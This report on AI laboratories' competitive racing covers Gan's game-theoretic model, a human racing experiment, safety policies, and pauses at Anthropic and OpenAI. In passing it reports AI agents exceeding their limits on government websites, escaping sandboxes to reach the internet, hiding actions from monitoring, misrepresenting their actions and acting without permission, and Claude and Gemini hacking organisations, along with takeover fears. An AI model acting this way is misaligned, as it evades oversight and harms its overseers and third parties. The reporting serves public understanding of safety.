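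*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a different result for a lasting slowdown in the supply of chips. In its model, if computing power grows half as fast, so does the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The laboratories Gan considers, by contrast, cut their share once and then benefit from the same growth in chips as before. But the 2025 model assumes that algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments, which rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

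### Racing against a common rule

Gan's common rule sets the research share that would maximise the three companies' joint profits. It does not count the public's losses in a catastrophe or customers' losses from waiting for better models.

| Scenario | Capability research, share of computing power | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
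| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three laboratories, no prize for arriving early | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Two laboratories race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The gap between racing and the common rule is large because they differ in the reduction in risk needed to justify waiting. Gan defines the value of a month as the cumulative hazard that one more month of delay would remove. At racing speed, this value is 8.3 per cent, equivalent to cutting the chance of catastrophe by about 2 percentage points.

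For a racing laboratory, arriving a month sooner is worth 2.75 per cent of its expected payoff: 0.25 from receiving profits earlier and 2.5 from better odds of winning the prize. But the laboratory bears only a third of the losses from the danger its speed adds, so it will not wait unless a month's delay reduces that danger by three times 2.75, or about 8.3 per cent. If a common rule delays all three laboratories equally, their odds of winning don't change, so the industry would accept a month's delay that reduces the danger by more than 0.25 per cent.

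The prize is the main cause of the race in this scenario, though its share depends on which cause is removed first. Removing the prize first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 63 of the 69 points that the common rule would remove. If Gan instead starts by making each laboratory count all the danger from its own research, the chance falls to 33 per cent, and the prize accounts for only the remaining 27 points. On average across the two orders, the prize accounts for 65 per cent of the 69 points. When the danger at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, that average drops to 44 per cent, so the prize is no longer the larger cause.

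Open publication could remove both causes. If every laboratory published its capability findings at once, they would all work from the same frontier and none could get ahead. A laboratory that did more research would bring everyone's arrival forward and raise the danger for everyone in the same proportion, so it would have no reason to discount that danger. In Gan's model, the laboratories then slow to the pace the common rule would set, without anyone imposing it.

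In practice, publishing research would not fully remove the incentive to race. Even a short delay before publication would give the publisher a head start, and research kept private would bring the incentive back. Foreign rivals could also use the published findings. The AI Futures Project recommends publishing all AI research under an international agreement, partly because doing so discourages capability work, but considers the idea less attractive if the United States does it alone.

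### How far the numbers can be trusted

These are scenario values, as Gan says. Four of them come from the AI Futures Project's illustrative example. Gan assumed that racing laboratories put half their computing power into research, then chose the strength of competition that would make them do so. His model therefore shows how strong competition would have to be to explain such a race, but it can't confirm that competition is that strong.

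Gan chose the value of safety research in a similar way. The AI Futures Project guessed that good regulation could cut the danger from 75 to 40 per cent, and he treated this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start of the takeoff. The figure of 64 per cent a year follows from that choice, so the model's result that time makes AI much safer comes from his assumption.

The 69-month figure extends these assumptions furthest. It requires safety research to remove 64 per cent of the remaining danger every year for almost six years, without ideas running out. It also requires computing power to keep doubling every six months, which would multiply it by nearly 3,000 over the period. If chip supply grew more slowly, the same research share would mean a much longer takeoff.

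The fit fails for some inputs. If the takeoff lasts less than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes a 50 per cent research share a stable choice. A laboratory would do better either to go as fast as possible, and so spend less time exposed to dangerous models, or to go very slowly. Short takeoffs are still a concern, because if Gan keeps the contest at its original strength, laboratories facing a takeoff of 9 or 12 months race at the maximum of 95 per cent. The fit also fails when the danger at full speed is below about 11.8 per cent, because laboratories would then choose a research share above 50 per cent even with no prize to win.

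### One company's restraint

Gan also calculates what happens if one laboratory slows down and the other two respond as they like.

| The restrained laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Chance of catastrophe, one restrained | Chance of catastrophe, all three restrained | Share of the common rule's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | 27% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | 28% |
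| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | 30% |

A company that almost stopped its capability research would therefore achieve about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if it bound everyone. Most of that benefit comes from removing the company's own share of the danger. Gan assumes that each laboratory creates a third of the industry's danger, so if one removes almost all of its share, the chance falls to about 61 per cent even if its rivals don't react. The rivals do slow down, because they have one fewer serious competitor for the prize, and this lowers the chance by another four points. If the danger came mainly from whichever laboratory was in front, one company's restraint could achieve much less.

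Rivals respond even less to a slight slowdown by one laboratory, and with Gan's inputs they don't react at all. They would speed up if the prize were smaller relative to the rest of the companies' value.

Gan's model leaves out the main reason a company might give for slowing down first, which is that doing so could influence its rivals. Each laboratory picks one research share and keeps it throughout, so none can set an example, win recruits by being careful or offer to slow further if others follow. Amodei's "race to the top" depends on these responses. Gan's result therefore gives the value of one company's restraint when nobody copies it.

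A company could also spend more on safety without slowing down. Gan tests this by raising every laboratory's safety share from 5 to 25 per cent. If the laboratories can still choose their speed, they race harder, because better safety makes racing less dangerous. They put all the remaining 75 per cent into capability research, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 per cent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it falls to 4 per cent.

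Gan reaches the same conclusion about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. The commitments cover internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, but set no limit on speed. In his model, the accord can reduce the danger but does not slow the race.

### What the proposed delays would buy

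The AI Futures Project has modelled the measures that Anthropic has adopted or proposed. Lifland gives the results for two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to AI that does nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
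| 60 to 90-day waiting period from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland estimates that delaying one pretraining run by six weeks, as Anthropic has done, pushes back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this slightly underestimates the effect. All these figures are medians of wide distributions. He also generously assumes that the 60 to 90-day period covers every small improvement to a model.

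A six-week delay has so little effect because the rest of the research continues. Staff keep finding better methods with the models they already have, and the delayed training run starts with those methods and more chips. The model should be better than the one the company would have trained in November, so the company recovers most of the lost time.

A waiting period slows the feedback loop directly, and it does so again with each new model. Suppose each generation doubles the speed of research. A laboratory that has to use the old model for another 14 days does only as much work as it could have done in 7 days with the new one, so it loses a week. Over four generations, it would lose four weeks. The later milestone slips further partly because more generations come before it.

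Gan's scenario allows a rough conversion of these delays into safety. Halving the research share adds 4.1 months and removes about 9 percentage points of danger, or a little over 2 points a month. At that rate, if the whole industry adopted them:

- a six-week delay in pretraining would remove less than a quarter of a point;
- a 14-day waiting period would remove about 2 points;
- a 60 to 90-day waiting period would remove roughly 8 to 11 points.

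Judging by the results for one restrained laboratory, Anthropic's 14-day wait alone would probably reduce the danger by well under one percentage point. If the danger at full speed were 25 per cent, each month of delay would reduce it by about 1.3 points instead of 2. Waiting periods may reduce it more than this if they add time late, when the AI Futures Project thinks time is most valuable.

A slowdown can also have benefits besides delaying new capabilities. Amodei said the pretraining delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to The Straits Times. Those repairs matter even if the delay sets the next model back by only three days.

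### Is a year or two enough?

In September, Amodei wanted an extra year or two for alignment work. In November, he said the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland thinks making them that small would take many years, even if AI speeds up the safety research.

By Gan's estimates, a one-year slowdown still leaves a 47 per cent chance of catastrophe, and lowering that to 6 per cent would take more than four extra years. This fits Lifland's view but is hardly independent support, because Gan took the estimates of both the initial risk and the benefit of a year's slowdown from Lifland's group.

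Some of the disagreement that seems to be about the value of extra time may be about how dangerous full speed is. If a year-long pause cut a 75 per cent risk to 40 per cent, the same proportional cut in cumulative hazard would turn a 25 per cent risk into 10 per cent and a 10 per cent risk into about 4 per cent. Someone who starts from a 10 per cent risk could reasonably think a year's pause would achieve a lot.

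All the modelled delays for Anthropic's measures are much shorter than Amodei's target. Even a 90-day waiting period would postpone the later milestone by only about five months. In September, Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a misaligned swarm of agents could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. If that timetable is right, a delay of two or four weeks would give little extra time to prepare.

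According to *Quickly, There's No Time*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wants a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state. Such a pause could be short or very long, depending on how fast the research went.

The timing of a delay matters as well as its length. felipecalerof argues that a pause that begins and ends before the critical period may add no time to that period, and could even shorten it, for example if chips pile up during the pause and make later progress faster. He therefore wants limits that governments can adjust as they learn more.

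Gan assumes that researchers learn as much from a month of safety work at the start of the takeoff as at the end. This makes an early slowdown attractive because the models in use are still fairly safe. The AI Futures Project expects researchers to learn more in later months because better models can help them. So the best time to slow down depends on how much AI can contribute to safety research.

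### Whether safety research can use the time

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues tested this directly in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026). They gave AI agents ten alignment failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The agents had to propose training methods and data that would reduce each failure without making the model much less capable.

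The agents' best methods greatly reduced the failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had not optimised for, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to devise a method, and their methods did worse than the agents' best. Starting from human ideas did not help the agents.

The comparison somewhat favours the agents, because the people had only one attempt and could not revise their methods. Still, it is good evidence that AI can speed up safety work when a benchmark can measure whether a method succeeded. Amodei and Lifland worry most about failures that nobody yet knows how to measure, and work on those requires judgement about which research is worth doing.

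The evidence here is much weaker. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. To make the answer key reliable, they had experienced researchers discuss their disagreements and revise their scores, then kept only the pairs on which the researchers felt strongly. They estimate that an experienced researcher would agree with the key 77 per cent of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

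Claude Fable 5, the best model in August, agreed with the researchers' preferences 60 per cent of the time, and Baig and colleagues put the weakest at about 41 per cent. Tossing a coin for all 92 pairs would give a score between 40 and 60 per cent about nineteen times out of twenty, so even Fable 5 did barely better than guessing. The researchers' preferences could be wrong, and a model with better taste than theirs would also score badly, but nobody has shown that any of these models has better taste.

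*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes how poor judgement could waste the time gained by a slowdown. Even if the AI doing the research is not trying to sabotage it, its results could contain systematic errors that neither people nor other models detect. Developers would then believe they had aligned the next model when they had not. Gan's model cannot represent this, because in it safety knowledge can only reduce danger. In practice, a year of flawed research could make a company confident enough to take a step it would otherwise have refused.

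Researchers could measure the value of an extra year of alignment research by holding capability fixed. They would keep a model from 2025, retrain it every six months with the newest alignment methods, and give it tests that nobody had used to develop those methods. If serious misbehaviour kept falling by about two-thirds a year, and the methods also worked on the next, more capable model, Amodei's extra year or two would look very valuable. If the decline soon stalled, or the methods failed on stronger models, Lifland's longer timetable would look more realistic. Researchers could also plant errors in automated safety work and count how many the reviewers caught.

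The effect of one company's restraint needs a different test. Embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Google DeepMind could record whether either company changed its training schedule or its own waiting period in response to Anthropic's waiting period. In Gan's model, the two companies hardly react to so small a step. If they followed Anthropic, acting alone would be worth considerably more than his figures suggest.

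## How people and laboratories have behaved under competitive pressure

The models described so far predict what a company would do if it calculated its own interests correctly. People may behave differently, but few researchers have tested them in a simulated AI race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited volunteers online, paired them and asked each to run a company in a technological race.

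### A race for two pounds

In every round, both players chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, and Unsafe moved it one and a half. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, 2.4 rather than 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 rather than 0.6 against one who chose Unsafe. A race lasted at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last, which makes the average length nine rounds.

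The company that had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, or shared them if the two were level. Only a player who won or tied then risked losing everything. The probability of this was the maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the pair.

The table shows what a player who makes the same choice every round could expect from a nine-round race, as calculated from these rules. The last column shows what people did from the second round on.

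| Maximum risk | Both Safe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Both Unsafe | Safe against an Unsafe rival | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 | 61 | 5 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 49 | 27 | 5 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 12 | 7 | 5 | 56.4% |

At a maximum risk of 10 per cent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does. At 60 and 90 per cent, the game is an assurance game, in which two players who trusted each other would both stay Safe. People still chose Unsafe more than half the time. They may have noticed that a lead of half a step is enough to win. Even at the 90 per cent maximum, a player who chose Unsafe once in nine rounds, against a rival who never did, would run only a 10 per cent risk and could expect 99 points instead of 59.

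Fernández Domingos and Han registered their predictions in advance, and the data did not support them. The 105 players with a 60 per cent maximum and the 136 with a 90 per cent maximum behaved almost identically. Players' appetite for risk, measured by an earlier choice between gambles, did not predict how they raced either. The 97 players with a 10 per cent maximum chose Unsafe more often, but the researchers added that group later. It was also 69 per cent South African, compared with 23 per cent for the group with a 60 per cent maximum. The difference in behaviour was not statistically significant in an analysis that adjusted for nationality and other personal characteristics.

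The researchers found the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, when they explored the data after these results. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to Unsafe. This result is barely statistically significant when the analysis includes each player's first choice (p = 0.048), and not significant otherwise (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again.

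The evidence that players responded to each other is somewhat better. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. Some of this may not be imitation, since some pairs could have been more aggressive throughout for other reasons. In an analysis that allowed for such differences between pairs, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed statistical significance.

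It is hard to say whether companies would be more or less careful than these players. The players were anonymous strangers who had little at stake and no way to make an agreement. But a careless player endangered only their own winnings, whereas much of the harm from a careless laboratory would fall on other people, so the laboratory has less reason to hold back. The players also cut corners even though they could see every choice their rival had made. None of them could stop, and even someone who always chose Safe kept advancing at two-thirds of full speed, so the experiment provides evidence about carelessness within a race but little about leaving one.

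### Promises that depend on rivals

Each laboratory has published a policy on what it would do about dangerous models, and each policy makes some allowance for what competitors do.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sorted models into safety levels. The company promised not to release a model until it had the safeguards for that model's level, and to define level 4 by the time it reached level 3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with level 3 protections, but had not set out the detailed warning signs for level 4 that the original policy had promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 version outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision. The company had disclosed the change, but only in a marked-up copy of the policy.

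The policy's third version, released in February 2026, made a larger change. It requires a company with a lead to delay development and deployment as needed, but only until the company loses its lead or has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Leads at the frontier are short, so the delay would usually end within months. If Anthropic were level with its rivals, this clause would require hardly any delay.

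In its 2018 charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first. The commitment would typically apply when a project had a better-than-even chance of success within two years, but OpenAI judges whether a rival is close enough and careful enough to qualify. The promise has had no visible effect on OpenAI's conduct. It kept competing with Google DeepMind after DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, called AGI "close at hand", and it has competed with Anthropic throughout.

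OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 allows the company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor releases an unsafe system. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework similarly describes some of its protective measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they benefit society much less if other developers don't protect their models. Whether Google DeepMind adopts these measures may therefore depend on whether others adopt something similar.

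Each of these allowances is defensible, because a second dangerous model may add little harm when one is already available. But together they could let the least careful company near the frontier lower the standard for everyone. One release without safeguards could lead OpenAI to relax its requirements, which would give Google DeepMind less reason to apply its own strictest ones. The duty to acknowledge a change publicly would at least make the decline visible.

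### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic's longest known act of restraint was delaying the release of its Mythos model. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held Mythos back from February to June 2026, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In April, Anthropic called the model too dangerous for the public, but an unauthorised group gained access to it on the day of the announcement.

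Anthropic first disclosed the pretraining delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, as one of the risks to investors. It said it had chosen to delay pretraining a new model "for more than a month" to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) from theft. Five weeks later, Amodei described the delay as a safety measure and gave its length as at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he promised to extend it if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January.

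Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already moved staff to safety and security, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference teams, which build and run its models. The company also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive work. More than 100 other employees are to follow. They are only about 2 per cent of a workforce of 5,300, but they include senior technical leaders, who are harder to spare.

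The 14-day waiting period is a smaller step, and Lotz reports that Amodei calls it experimental. The blog techtrenches.dev objects that Amodei mentions nobody who would check the 14 days or record which jobs used the new model. It also quotes Amodei's own remark that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

On 16 October, according to the same blog, Politico reported on a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress. The bill would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules on risk disclosure and outside evaluation. Two days later, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the language on state law, and Amodei's November outline was much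 stricter. The draft suggests that before public criticism, Anthropic was willing to accept a law that would rarely have stopped any developer.

### What Anthropic told investors

Wang and Soni (2026) saw a draft of Anthropic's IPO prospectus in September and described it in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*. In the draft, Anthropic warned that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. The company said its revenue depends on new models and called frequent releases "inherent to remaining at the frontier". It also described returns on its safety spending as uncertain.

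Anthropic also warned investors of the opposite danger, that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while acknowledging that capability could outpace safety.

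The warnings in Anthropic's prospectus support the premise that a laboratory expects to lose something by slowing down, because Anthropic could face legal trouble if it misled shareholders. They are not forecasts, since companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

Mowshowitz goes further and reads the filing as a business plan based on recursive self-improvement, in which Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it. In November, Amodei called the full version of recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do". Anthropic can hold both positions only if it can stay competitive while keeping people involved in the process.

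Wang and Soni report that in a sample week in July, about 6 per cent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety, less than the roughly 9 per cent in Gan's model of an all-out race. That week may be unrepresentative, and it came before the company moved staff to safety work.

Shareholders could not easily force Anthropic to hurry. According to Mowshowitz, a special share gives the founders 50.1 per cent of the votes on ordinary matters. The founders could therefore choose a longer delay than other investors wanted, though they may still care about the share price because it affects how cheaply the company can raise money and pay staff.

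### OpenAI's pauses and Google's releases

OpenAI has halted work on its most capable models twice, both times after its agents exceeded their limits. The first halt, in July, followed the attack on Hugging Face. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported the second on 26 September. That halt came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted unexpectedly on federal government websites. The company said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and that it expected to need more pauses.

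OpenAI's later account differs on the timing and the cause. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. The pause therefore started on about 20 September, several days before the public heard of it. OpenAI now attributed it to a research model that had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. The company did not announce that training had resumed until 23 October, so for three weeks a rival could have kept its own training paused to match OpenAI without knowing that OpenAI had already restarted.

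OpenAI used the time to test its defences with teams of AI agents. The agents found ways to escape their restricted environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI then closed off those routes. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had fixed everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

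OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September, which it had planned to launch in October, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model misrepresented its actions more often than earlier versions and acted without asking permission. OpenAI kept the underlying model for further training and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI's own tests prevented the October launch, but the company had earlier released GPT-6 Astra even though its testers could not determine whether that model was safe.

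Google DeepMind is not publicly known to have paused or to have delayed training during these months. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. It also quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick, who said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement". Google may have delayed something without announcing it, but its visible conduct changed least after Hassabis endorsed a slower pace.

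The table sets the laboratories' restraint beside their releases after the heads of the companies spoke out on 12 September.

| Date in 2026 | Restraint | Releases |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 September | OpenAI pauses training | None |
| 22 September | OpenAI's pause continues | Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Anthropic) |
| 1 October | OpenAI's pause ends | None |
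| Mid-October to 18 November | Anthropic discloses a pretraining delay on 26 October | Four Gemini 4 models (Google) |
| November | Anthropic puts off pretraining until January | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (Anthropic), GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) |

These releases broke no promise made on 12 September, because nobody had promised to stop launching models. Some of the models had probably finished training before then. But customers and investors saw little sign of a slowdown that autumn. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Anthropic did hold back the general release of some newer models until it could detect misuse better, and that Amodei wrote of "costly delays".

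### How much the restraint cost, and who could check it

The Mythos hold was probably the largest sacrifice of these acts, if Amodei's account is right, because it used up part of a lead in a market where leads are short. OpenAI lost a launch just before its annual developer conference when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The 11-day pause was a much smaller sacrifice. How much Anthropic gave up by delaying pretraining is still unknown, since the model it postponed would not have been on sale by December anyway.

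OpenAI's pauses are weaker evidence of voluntary restraint because they followed incidents and came while the company was under legal pressure. Asianet Newsable reported that Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop OpenAI from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and that a Senate hearing on rogue agents was due that week. A company in that position might pause even if it cared only about its own interests.

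But an incident does not always lead to a pause. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar cases at the other laboratories. In July, after reviewing 141,000 evaluation runs, Anthropic announced that Claude had hacked three organisations. Google disclosed in September, only after the Wall Street Journal asked, that Gemini had broken into three companies in May. Neither company is known to have halted training in response. These intrusions drew less attention than the attack on Hugging Face, so whether a laboratory pauses may depend on how serious or how public the incident is. Anthropic's later pretraining delay is unusual because, according to Amodei, no incident or credible concern about one prompted it.

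Outsiders can confirm cancelled launches and late releases more easily than changes to training. Customers could see that GPT-6.1 Astra never arrived, but nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining or will see when it starts. The October prospectus is the best evidence that the delay is real, because a false statement there would carry legal risk. It also shows that Anthropic decided on the delay before the essay that publicised it.

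A laboratory could really pause pretraining and still lose little. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the time and chips on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that a whistleblower would probably expose a pause that was only a cover for racing ahead. Both points are reasonable, and a record of how Anthropic used its chips in November and December would show which is closer to the truth.

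Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing despite near-term disadvantages and sometimes has not. In other cases, he thinks, circumstances that outsiders cannot easily see leave it little choice. For example, a company short of chips could postpone a launch and then describe the delay as caution.

### Whether rivals followed

No laboratory has publicly slowed its training to match another's restraint. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5 two days after news of OpenAI's pause, on the same day OpenAI shelved its own model. The launch is weak evidence of how Anthropic would respond to a longer pause, since companies prepare launches well in advance. Google and OpenAI had more time to respond to Anthropic's pretraining delay, which had been public for almost six weeks by early December. But few people noticed it in the prospectus, and only five days had passed since Amodei publicised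 it.

By contrast, Altman had promised within hours to copy Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators. OpenAI lost no training time by making that promise, but it would lose some by matching a six-week delay.

Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley, suggests the influence may have run the other way. He estimates that safety problems slowed OpenAI that autumn by about as much as Anthropic's planned delay, and he suspects that Anthropic was also less worried about Chinese competitors. If so, Anthropic held back when it thought it would lose little ground, as a company in an assurance game would. He offers no inside knowledge, and a company that simply wanted better security would have done the same.

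### Why weeks are easier than years

Two laboratories have slowed down and stayed competitive, contrary to the most extreme version of the argument about competition, which holds that none can. Anthropic held Mythos back for about four months and still had the top-ranked model in November. OpenAI stopped training for 11 days, cancelled a launch and had a new flagship model on sale within two months.

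But the harm to a laboratory from waiting probably grows faster than the length of the wait. A laboratory three months ahead that delayed by six weeks would lose half its lead but still have the best model. If it delayed by a year, it would be nine months behind a rival that had kept going, and even customers who would tolerate a slightly older model would have good reason to leave. A laboratory that started level with its rival would fall that far behind sooner.

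A company can also get through a short delay by selling models it has already finished. Anthropic put off training one model while it sold Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. If it stopped for years, it would run out of new models to sell but still have to pay for computing power. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash and short-term investments at about $131 billion and its computing commitments at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic could easily survive a few weeks without a new model, but it needs years of large revenues to meet those commitments.

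WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay. But the rise is a poor measure of what investors thought of the delay, because MSCI was adding the company to its global indexes that day and funds that track the indexes had to buy the shares, as techtrenches.dev points out. Even if investors did welcome the delay, they may have done so because it was short and made an expensive security failure less likely.

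The companies could also expect to meet the conditions for ending their pauses so far. OpenAI had software to patch and access to restrict, and Anthropic had security and alignment work to finish. None of the three has tried the kind of pause that a dangerous level of capability might require, in which a laboratory waits for the solution to a problem that nobody yet knows how to solve while its competitors overtake it.

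Anthropic's decision in January could provide stronger evidence. If its safety work were unfinished and OpenAI or Google had moved clearly ahead, extending the delay would hurt it far more than the first six weeks did.

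## Can rivals check each other and lawfully agree?

If Anthropic extends its training delay in January, OpenAI and Google will have no way to verify it. To stop together, the laboratories would have to agree on what to measure, let somebody check it and find a lawful way to make the agreement.

### Limits on computing power

Regulators first turned to computing power because they could track it. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that larger training runs needed more chips and electricity, which were scarce, and that regulators could roughly predict a model's capability from those inputs. A developer also has to reserve its chips in advance, so an agency could stop a run before it produced a dangerous model.

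Kaplan's disclosure that most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train has weakened the case for this measure. His colleague Sam McCandlish says in IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* that a legal threshold of 10²⁶ could miss some very capable models, and that the rules did not cover the attack on Hugging Face because they relied on that threshold. Since June, Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ instead. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently. But any fixed threshold goes out of date. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, they would cancel out a tenfold cut in the threshold in about two years.

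Small training runs are also easier to hide. An H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, does roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. At that rate, reaching 10²⁶ operations in three months would take about 32,000 chips, but reaching 10²⁵ would take only about 3,200. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the forum user backslashN sees this as very bad news for international agreements such as Plan A, which lets companies publish new algorithms on the assumption that governments monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's statement covered only "most" of its models, so the largest, such as Mythos, may well have used more operations. His correction makes the problem less immediate, but more efficient methods will keep reducing how large a cluster must be to pose a danger.

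### Perplexity and capability scores

Pachocki's alternative is to limit how well a model predicts text, regardless of how much computing power went into training it. In his post for OpenAI, he expects new transformative capabilities to appear when pretraining loss, the logarithm of perplexity, falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. He wants developers to agree on how to test such models before anyone uses them. They would also commit not to cross a shared limit until they reached a concrete milestone in monitoring, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

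The labs would have to agree quickly. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of 0.76, and at the pace METR calculated for 2026, the company would need less than five months to go from there to 0.70.

Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't measure progress made after pretraining and has an unknown floor. He also warns that it doesn't correspond to any task people care about, and that outsiders can't compare laboratories' scores directly because the laboratories train on different data and test on different texts.

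Scores are hard to compare partly because models can split the same text into fragments of different lengths. Suppose two models read the same 1,000 characters. One splits them into 250 fragments with an average loss of 0.90, for a total of 225. The other splits them into 200 longer fragments with an average loss of 1.10, for a total of 220. The second model has the higher average loss but predicts the passage slightly better. Dividing each total by the number of characters would correct for this. The companies would still have to choose a common text, and an evaluator would have to keep it secret, because a laboratory could lower its loss by training on it.

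Even a perfect common test would not answer Kaplan's main objection, which is that loss indicates the least a model can do but not the most. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of two OpenAI models. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876 and scored 137 on Anthropic's capabilities index, while o3 had a higher loss, about 0.90, but scored 149. A limit on loss would therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

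Such a limit could also lead laboratories to pretrain smaller models and rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports a further objection from Anthropic that laboratories could use the waiting time to find better training methods. A limit on computing power has the same weakness.

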